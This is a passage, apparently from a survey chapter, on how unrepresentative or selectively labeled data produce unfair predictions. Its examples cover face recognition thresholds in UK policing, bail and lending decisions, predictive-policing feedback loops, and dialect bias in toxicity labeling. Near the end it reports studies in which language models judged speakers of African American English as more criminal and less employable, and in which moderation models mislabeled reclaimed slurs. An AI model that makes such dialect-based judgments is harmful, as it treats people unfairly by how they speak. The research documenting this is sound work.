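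### Collecting, reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Collecting more cases from the small group adds information, which reweighting and changes to the training objective cannot do. It is usually the most expensive remedy, and it helps only while the model's error on that group is still falling as cases are added. Chen and colleagues argue that in medicine and criminal justice, collecting more cases should come before methods that equalize error rates by making some predictions worse.

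A cheaper option is to reweight the sample. If it contains 9,500 records from the large group and 500 from the small one, the builder can count each small-group record 19 times. Training then minimizes the average of the two groups' error rates, so it no longer favors the change that corrected 19 errors in the large group and added 15 in the small one. But the repeated records still describe only 500 people, so the model may learn patterns peculiar to them. Reweighting also reduces precision for patterns that the two groups share. By a standard formula, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, the 10,000 weighted records give only as much precision as 1,900 unweighted ones.

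Training for the worst-off group goes further by measuring each group's error as the program learns and giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest. This can help when the model has not learned patterns particular to that group. It works badly for a group like B in the learning-curve table, whose error stays near 23% however much weight it gets, and it may make predictions for other groups less accurate without helping B.

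### When a group's share of the data matters

These remedies assume that a model performs better on a group when that group makes up more of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and colored pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a base model on a random part of each dataset, then retrained its last layer on sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They compared many ways of dividing the data into groups, such as by age, sex, ethnicity, image type and image source.

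Raising a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% improved accuracy on that group by anywhere from nothing to about 14 points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none from that source.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that extra data helps most when the group was rare in the original data, when the base model performed badly on it, or when its labels were imbalanced. None reliably predicted the effect. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but increasing their share did not improve the model's performance on them.

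Their own explanation concerns the way a model represents its inputs. Before making a prediction, the model converts each image or text into a list of numbers. If people with the same label get similar lists whichever group they belong to, the model can learn about one group from the other. If the lists differ, it needs examples from both. Alloula and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. They proved that if this distance is at most ε for each label, then changing the mix of groups changes a group's accuracy by at most

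2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

If ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the group's accuracy could change by at most 4 points. The proof applies when retraining leaves the representation fixed.

The clearest test used colored digits, which a model had to sort into odd and even. This requires recognizing the digits' shapes but not their colors. As predicted, withholding all the red or all the green digits made little difference, while withholding digits above or below 5 sharply reduced accuracy on them. In the other datasets too, accuracy on groups with more distinct representations depended more on their share of the data. The evidence that this separation causes the dependence is weaker. When the researchers trained a model to reduce the separation by about 13%, the effect of a group's share fell from 1 point to roughly zero, but it was already small.

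In most of these experiments, the base model had already trained on a random sample of everyone, so a share of 0% did not mean that the model had no training data from the group. This makes the lack of effect less surprising. But when the researchers trained models from scratch without one group, accuracy again fell most for the groups with the most distinct representations.

They then retrained two large radiology models, each originally trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. They suggest measuring the separation between groups before paying for balanced data, and warn that others could misuse the findings to avoid collecting data on marginalized groups. A coarse division such as white and non-white can also hide smaller groups that need more data.

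Alloula and colleagues cite four studies in which other researchers found that balancing helps, including one by Idrissi and colleagues (2022). Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers balanced. In a standard test in this field, a model must recognize water birds, most of which appear against water in the training pictures, so the model can learn to look for water. Adding water birds on land breaks this misleading link, which is different from simply increasing a group's share.

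Even where the mix of subgroups matters, equal shares may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an idealized model with four subgroups for 117,649 mixes. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the subgroups, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

### Face recognition and the choice of threshold

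Much of the concern about unrepresentative samples began with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The programs are now old, and their task was different from face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. A face recognition program scores the similarity of the two photographs and declares a match if the score is above a threshold.

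British police use such a program to compare pictures of unknown suspects with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a government-commissioned test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The testers used pictures of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody photographs. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. In the table, a false positive is a search for an absent person that returned at least one candidate.

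| Threshold | Correct matches | False positives, everyone | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times that for white women. At 0.70 the ratio fell to five, but the gap grew to 57 percentage points. The ratio of 100 is imprecise because there were very few false positives for white people at 0.80. Their rate was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04 points, as expected if all the false positives came from a single person. The rate for Black women is much better established, at 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points. That standard error is still about twice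 as large as expected from the number of searches, probably because several pictures of the same face tend to produce the same mistakes.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the program then found the correct match for only 87% of Black people, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people.

A false positive mainly affects the person in the database, whom police may then treat as a possible suspect. Which people are wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched equally often for each combination of sex and ethnicity, Black women would make up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that if police instead searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%.

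### How police responded

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

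That fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by about 7 percentage points, but the test pictures were mostly clear, and real pictures of suspects vary more. The real database holds more than 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as in the test. False positives generally become more common as a database grows, so the rates in actual use may be higher than the table's. The Home Office and the police would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

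In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the UK's data regulator, the ICO, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. The Home Office said that trained officers review every result, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Human review does not always prevent wrongful arrests. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the American science policy organization FAS counted at least nine linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. One of the people arrested was a woman who was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

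The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. It said the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" in independent testing and would undergo further tests in early 2026. How reassuring that result is depends on the threshold and the number of errors in the test. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same 401 people to test a program that scans live video. At a threshold of 55, only three of them triggered a false alert, too few to show a difference between groups, and the testers judged the program equitable. At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the testers judged the program inequitable for a watchlist of 18,000 people.

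### Whether training data caused the gaps

Nobody has established how much of the gap in the police software comes from its training data. The laboratory's report gives error rates but does not cover their causes.

The US standards agency NIST, which regularly tests face recognition algorithms, discusses possible causes of errors in *FRTE Demographics*. False negatives depend strongly on picture quality, for example whether the lighting suits a person's skin or the camera suits their height. False positives occur even in excellent pictures, mainly because some faces are alike. They can be more common in one group if the algorithm gives pairs of different people in that group higher similarity scores, which NIST says can happen when the training data contain too few examples of the group.

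The gaps have not disappeared as the technology has improved. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST researcher, gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest tests of algorithms that compare two pictures.

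Some evidence suggests that training data matter. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues cite researchers who built a large set of face pictures balanced by race and reported more consistent results across race and sex. Alloula and colleagues' explanation also suggests that balance could matter more for faces than for X-rays, because a face recognition program has to represent the features that distinguish people. They did not test this. To find out whether the balance of training data matters for a particular product, its maker would have to retrain it with different shares of each group and compare the false positive rates at the same overall error rate. NIST cannot run that experiment because it tests finished algorithms as black boxes.

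## Finding whose outcomes were never recorded

A sample can include enough people from every group and still lack many of their outcomes, a problem called selective labels. A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, and a court sees reoffending only by people it released.

With selective labels, a builder can test a stricter policy on old records but not a more generous one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company could look up whether people repaid if loan officers had approved them but the model would have refused them. It had no repayment records for people the officers had refused but the model would have approved, because they never received loans.

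### Why a larger dataset does not help

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants whose files are identical. Half of them have supportive relatives, and 10% of this half would reoffend if released. The other half have none, and 40% of them would reoffend if released. The judge sees the relatives in the courtroom, but nobody records this in the files. The judge releases 90% of the defendants with support and 20% of those without.

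| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 550 | 85 (15%) |
| Jailed | 450 | 165 (37%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

A model trained only on released defendants will give everyone a risk of 15%, which is far too low for the people in jail. With data on a million released defendants, it would estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. Testing the model on records kept out of training would not expose the error, because those records also come only from released defendants.

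If the judge had relied only on the file, released and jailed defendants with the same file would have the same risk, and the model could learn the jailed defendants' risk from the released ones. Even then, this would work only if the court had released some people with each kind of file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the decision-maker used only recorded information. One reason is that these corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones, and if judges always jail people with a certain record, no released defendants have that record.

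### Learning from lenient judges

Some judges release more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences to compare an algorithm with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes. It tests this method, called contraction, on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 cases.

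- The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court.
- The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 fail to return.
- An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and picks out the riskiest 100 for jail. If 50 of those 100 failed to return, the other 800 account for 130 failures.

The algorithm releases as many people as the strict judge, with 10 fewer failures, and the court's records contain every outcome in the comparison.

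This method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge handled mostly minor offenses, the low number of failures could be due to easier cases. The method also tests the algorithm only on people the lenient judge released. That judge had already jailed 100 others, perhaps for reasons not in the file, and an algorithm working alone might release some of them.

A researcher can estimate the risk of those 100 people by extrapolating. In this example, when a judge releases 80% of defendants, 17.5% of those released fail to return, and when a judge releases 90%, 20% fail to return. If the trend continued in a straight line, 22.5% would fail to return if a judge released everyone, which implies 45 failures among the 100 in jail. But no judge in the data releases everyone, so the court cannot check whether the trend continues that way.

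*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime (here mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Contraction alone cannot produce these figures. To jail the same number of people as the judges but choose them better, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how those people would have behaved. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, raises the further difficulty that judges may have aims besides preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as rehabilitation or appropriate punishment.

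### Testing advice in a randomized trial

A randomized trial can show how an algorithm's advice changes human decisions, even though outcomes are missing for everyone who was refused. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, which D'Amour explains. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants between loan officers who see an AI system's advice and officers who do not.

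| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 630 | 70 | 300 |
| With advice | 660 | 60 | 280 |

Because the lender divided the applicants at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with advice approved 30 more of them, so they refused about 30 fewer. The lender can therefore learn how the advice changed both kinds of error without knowing how many good borrowers either group of officers refused. The method assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on whether they get the loan, not on how the officer decided or what happened to other applicants.

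The trial can only set limits on how well the AI system would perform alone. Suppose the system would approve 80 of the people whom officers refused, and that a good loan earns one unit while a default loses six. Those 80 loans would earn 80 units if everyone repaid and lose 480 if everyone defaulted. Without further information, the lender knows only that the result lies in that range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both halves of the trial. Among the applicants whom the system would approve, they count repayments in the half with more repayments and defaults in the half with more defaults. D'Amour points out that this gives a narrower range than the method Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested, which compares the system only with the most lenient human decision-makers.

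Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to an experiment that tested a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. They found that the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the score made decisions less accurate. These results are less favorable to algorithms than the New York simulation, but the experiment used a simple existing score in a different court, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a new model on a large set of local cases.

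### How patrols produce their own evidence

In policing, selective labels can create a feedback loop. Police record crimes where they patrol, and a predictive system then uses those records to direct future patrols. A website that learns from clicks can create a similar loop, because people mostly click on what it already shows them.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Patrols log five crimes a day in total. If they always go to the district with more records, the count after ten days is 110 to 40, and A's share has risen from 60% to 73%. If they divide their time according to the recorded shares, they log three crimes a day in A and two in B. After ten days the count is 90 to 60, so A's share is still 60%, and the extra records make this false figure look better supported.

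In Osoba and Welser's policing simulation, the false gap between two groups with equal crime grew because the system focused more on the group with more recorded enforcement, so offenses in that group were more likely to be caught. They say a similar algorithm might be useful for choosing where to drill for oil, but they object to it in policing because they think enforcement should be proportional to crime.

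Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed mathematically what happens when police patrol districts in proportion to their recorded crime. In their model, each recorded crime is a colored ball in an urn, with one color for each district. To decide where to go, an officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

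When the districts have equal crime, A's long-run share is random but on average equals its starting share. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will usually settle between about 50% and 70%. If it starts with six and four, the range is about 30% to 86%. A longer history therefore makes the outcome more predictable but also keeps it closer to the mistaken starting share.

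The loop amplifies even slight differences in crime rates. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. If the districts start with equal records, B supplies 52% of the new ones. Once B has 52% of all records, it gets 52% of the patrols and supplies 55% of the new records, so its share keeps growing.

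Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where officers go. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in area A and 20% in area B, so A should get a third of the patrols. If the system uses only crimes that officers discover, A ends up with no patrols. If it gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 27% of the patrols. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which they may not do.

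### Correcting for where police look

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled districts. With two districts, the system keeps each record from one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B, patrols log three crimes a day in A and two in B. The system keeps 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B, an average of 1.2 a day from each. The new records now reflect equal crime, so A's share moves toward 50%, although it is still 58% after ten days.

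This discards about half of the discovered crimes. The system could instead keep them all and give each one less weight the more often police patrol the district where it was discovered. Neither version works if police never visit one of the districts, since it would have no records. Both also assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail when this is untrue.

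They tested the correction on data for Oakland, California, from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac had fed police records of drug crime into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. The program would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, according to an account from the American Mathematical Society, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This disparity came from the existing records, but Lum and Isaac also found a feedback effect when they added arrests in the targeted areas.

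For one pair of Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues started with 609 recorded incidents in the first and seven in the second. The first area had 99% of the records but 61% of the estimated drug use. In the urn model, the first area ended up with all the patrols. In 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the patrol allocation varied widely and did not settle at the correct share. With the correction, it varied around 61%.

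These simulations do not show what happened in cities that used PredPol. The company told Mic, for its article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Victims often report crimes such as car theft themselves, so patrols influence those records less.

The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders later studied data from Los Angeles and said the overall arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the areas. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been relying on the same distorted records.

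### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people a year and investigates thousands of them for fraud. In 2017 it began using a model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, that gave each recipient a risk score based on attributes such as age, gender and ability in Dutch. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the training data came from 12,707 past investigations. The training data therefore included no outcomes for people the city had never investigated.

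Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model's training data, code and model file. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics expert it consulted, called the model's predictions essentially "random guessing". The city had stopped using the model in 2021.

A model like this learns what share of investigations found a violation, so investigating one group more often does not by itself make that group look riskier. It can do so in a policing system, which may learn from the number of recorded crimes instead. But the reasons for investigating people can still bias the model's predictions. Suppose a city routinely checks 2,000 single mothers and finds violations in 10% of cases. It checks 200 single men, but only after tip-offs, and finds violations in 40%. If the data leave out the tip-offs, the model will rate single men as four times as risky as single mothers, even if both groups break the rules equally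 often.

In this example, the error harms the group that the city investigated less. The city could find the error by checking a random sample of each group. If it instead retrained the model on people the model had flagged, it would learn little about people with low scores, and violations among them would stay hidden.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes at random. A lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a welfare office can check a random sample of recipients. Ensign and colleagues note that police who chose districts entirely at random would learn the true crime rates.

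Random approvals cost the invented lender least near the threshold. If its scores are right, each loan to an applicant with a 20% risk of default loses 0.4 units on average. Making 400 of these loans would cost 160 units and measure the group's default rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a true rate of 20% from the lender's 14% threshold. Making 400 loans at a 60% risk would cost 1,280 units and be much less likely to change any decisions.

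The lender should also experiment more at the start, when it knows least. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) studies how to balance the losses from experimenting against the benefit to later decisions. In its simplest case, which ignores differences between applicants' features, the best policy is to approve people generously at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate.

The lender pays for most of these experiments, although a borrower who defaults may also end up with a worse credit record. In welfare, much of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. If 5% of recipients have broken the rules, a random check of 500 people will put about 475 innocent people through an investigation. Rotterdam investigated one woman and suspended her benefits for two days over bank statements, and she told reporters that it took her two years to recover. Random checks at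 least spread this burden evenly, and a city can make them less intrusive. Random decisions by courts are harder to justify, because releasing someone may endanger the public and jailing someone takes away their freedom.

Reject inference costs a lender much less. The lender estimates how the applicants it refused would have behaved, then trains a model on those estimates along with the real outcomes. It may assume, for example, that refused applicants default as often as approved applicants with similar files, or somewhat more often. These estimates add no new evidence about the refused applicants. In the court example, assigning the released defendants' 15% risk to the jailed defendants would badly understate their true risk of 37%. Doubling it to 30% would be closer, but the court would have no basis in the files for doing so. Tolan describes a more careful approach, in which researchers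 assume that the recorded features explain most past decisions, then check how much their results change if that assumption is wrong.

Calculating bounds, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, requires fewer assumptions and no experiments on people. But the bounds may be too wide to show whether a new system is better. If the lender keeps its old policy for that reason, it will continue to refuse applicants who would have repaid. D'Amour notes that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt applicants and do not appear in the repayment data. A lender that looks only at its recorded losses will therefore miss the harm to applicants.

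## Checking that the data mean the same thing across cultures

In cultural variation, the same data mean different things in different groups, so the right prediction for the same input depends on the group. A single rule for everyone will then be wrong for some people, even with a very large sample that includes enough people from every group and all their outcomes.

### When a rare name is a warning sign

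Twitter, Google+ and the games company Blizzard Entertainment argued that real names keep people civil online, and flagged or deleted accounts whose names looked false. Osoba and Welser note that the checks relied heavily on Western naming customs. The example comes from Hardt's *How big data is unfair*, where a unique name is a warning sign among white Americans but ordinary in ethnic groups with more diverse names.

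Suppose a website has 10,000 accounts, and its staff have checked by hand which ones are fake.

| | Accounts | Fake | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, common name | 8,500 | 85 | 1% |
| Group A, rare name | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Group B, common name | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Group B, rare name | 600 | 24 | 4% |

In group A, an account with a rare name is 50 times as likely to be fake as one with a common name, while in group B it is no more likely to be fake. A model whose only input is whether a name is rare will assign a 25% risk to all 1,100 accounts with rare names, which is half the true risk in group A and six times the true risk in group B.

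If the site suspends every account with a rare name, it wrongly suspends 250 of the 8,665 real users in group A (3%) and 576 of the 960 in group B (60%). Group B has a tenth of the accounts but 70% of the wrongful suspensions.

With ten million accounts in the same proportions, the model would still learn 25%. Adding only accounts from group B would lower that figure, making it more accurate for group B and less accurate for group A. More data can help only if the model also has a feature that distinguishes the groups, such as the language a person uses on the site. It then needs enough cases from group B to learn the second pattern.

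The difference can be even larger than in this example. Hardt points out that a feature may make an outcome more likely in the general population but less likely in a minority.

### When labelers misread a dialect

Labels can also vary between cultures, and this is harder to notice because builders normally test a model against its labels. Social networks find toxic posts with classifiers trained on posts that people have labeled, and many of those people do not speak the dialect they are judging.

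In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words whether it is in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. In both collections, labelers had marked tweets in this dialect as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets.

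The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that labelers had not marked as offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in the English typical of white users. The second wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5% as abusive. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94% against 87.5%, so a tester who compared only accuracy would have missed the problem. The researchers calculated these figures by treating the labels as correct, so if a labeler misread a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier flagged it too, it counted as a success.

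To find out whether labelers were misreading African American English, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were prompted to think about the author's likely race. The table shows the share of answers that called a tweet in African American English offensive.

| | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
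|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Told the dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Told to consider race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The words were the same in each condition, so the labels depended partly on what the workers knew about the author. The experiment does not show which labels were right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

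Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five collections. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to find toxic posts while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on posts in that dialect and barely affected performance otherwise.

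That remedy makes sense when dialect should not affect the decision. It works less well when a word's meaning depends on who uses it, because the classifier then needs the information that the training discourages it from using.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, so the same word can express friendship or contempt. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024), Resende, Nery and colleagues still found bias against African American English in most of the tools they tested, which included Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective. Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing it with language models that receive a moderation policy in ordinary words.

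Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether the newer systems do better. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. The researchers compared these labels with the decisions of four moderation models, four general-purpose models and Perspective.

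The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every score was below zero. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that was the share of posts that were reclaimed uses. Only two systems did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions.

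The added definitions made two other models worse. They helped Google's moderation model, ShieldGemma, recognize reclaimed uses, but mainly because they also made it more lenient toward derogatory posts, so it could miss more real abuse. Another moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers designed it to screen chatbot conversations. The sample was small, and the general-purpose models were older, such as GPT-4o.

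### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

Many programs that try to detect AI-written text use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity. Text by people writing in a second language can have low perplexity too, because they often use a narrower range of words and sentence structures. Low perplexity is therefore a useful warning sign in text by native speakers, but it can be an ordinary trait of text by second-language writers.

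*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

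The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so the comparison alone does not show that vocabulary was the cause. To test this, the researchers used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary. When it gave the TOEFL essays the word choices of a native speaker, the detectors' false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

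Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and newer products may do much better. The detection company Pangram compared its detector with Turnitin's on texts of at least 300 words. It reports false positive rates of 0.02% on second-language English and zero on native English, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for Turnitin. By these figures, the gap between the groups has almost disappeared, but Pangram has a commercial interest in the results.

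*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a less favorable summary from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, concludes that false positive rates vary widely between tools and are highest for students who learned English later. It also mentions a study of 160 genuine assignments that found no false positives. That is weak evidence of a very low rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 1.4% of assignments would still flag none of 160 about one time in ten.

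*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats academic writing in a second language as a distinct style whose recurring features make it predictable. A detector that relies on predictability would keep misjudging this style even with more examples of it. It would need other evidence that a machine wrote the text.

### Language models that judge a speaker's dialect

A defendant's dialect is not evidence of guilt. A language model may still associate the two, because it is trained on text in which people express prejudices about how others speak.

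In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them, without mentioning race. One setting used 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning in both dialects. *Nature* published the study as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

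In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. They sentenced defendants guilty of first-degree murder to death rather than life in prison 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Further tests indicated that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard grammar could not adequately explain the results.

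Asking the models about race directly would not have revealed this. GPT-4's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "intelligent" when the researchers asked about African Americans, but "aggressive" and "ignorant" when they gave it only the dialect. Larger models were better at processing African American English but had stronger negative associations with it. Training on human feedback improved the models' descriptions of African Americans but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

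More recent studies still find such effects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap between dialects on each trait as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models rated the tweets separately, the gap for being articulate was 0.59 to 0.69 in favor of Standard American English, a medium-sized effect. When the models rated both tweets together, most gaps grew, by an average of 52% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Using a model to rank job applicants is more like rating the tweets together, so a test that presents one applicant at a time may understate the bias.

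Kondapally and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. This narrowed the gaps for some traits and widened them for others.

Dialect can also change how a model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on sentences that began in African American English. All six tended to prefer a continuation in Standard American English to one that matched the speaker's dialect. Grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran reduced the preference and worked about twice as well as the best alternative tested.

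None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Beyond American English

Most of this evidence concerns one American dialect, but similar problems occur elsewhere. According to Kondapally and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that language models associated speakers of some German dialects with more negative traits than speakers of standard German. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared prompts in Singaporean English with prompts in standard English from a user who claimed to be Singaporean. Two models responded differently to the dialect than to the stated identity, so a builder who tests only one of these cues may miss problems with the other. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

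A platform that moderates many languages could translate every post into English before scoring it. This avoids training a new model for each language, but the translation can remove the details that show whether a word is friendly or insulting. The platform could instead hire people to label posts in each language, but speakers of the same language in different countries may judge the same words differently.

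Suppose 80% of labelers in country A would call a post offensive, but only 20% in country B. If three-quarters of the labelers come from country A, 65% of all labelers will call it offensive, and a majority vote will label it offensive for both countries.

The platform can distinguish a cultural difference from careless work by comparing agreement within and between countries. In this example, two labelers from the same country agree 68% of the time, and two from different countries agree 32%. If the labelers were simply careless, agreement would be about as low within countries as between them.

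Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues argued in 2021 that fairness methods built on American categories fit India poorly. A check for racial discrimination would miss discrimination by caste or religion. Methods developed in the United States also tend to assume that each record describes one person, but several members of an Indian household may share a phone. If a lender scores people on their phone use, it may judge a woman partly by what her husband and children do on the same phone.

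### Testing whether a measure works the same way

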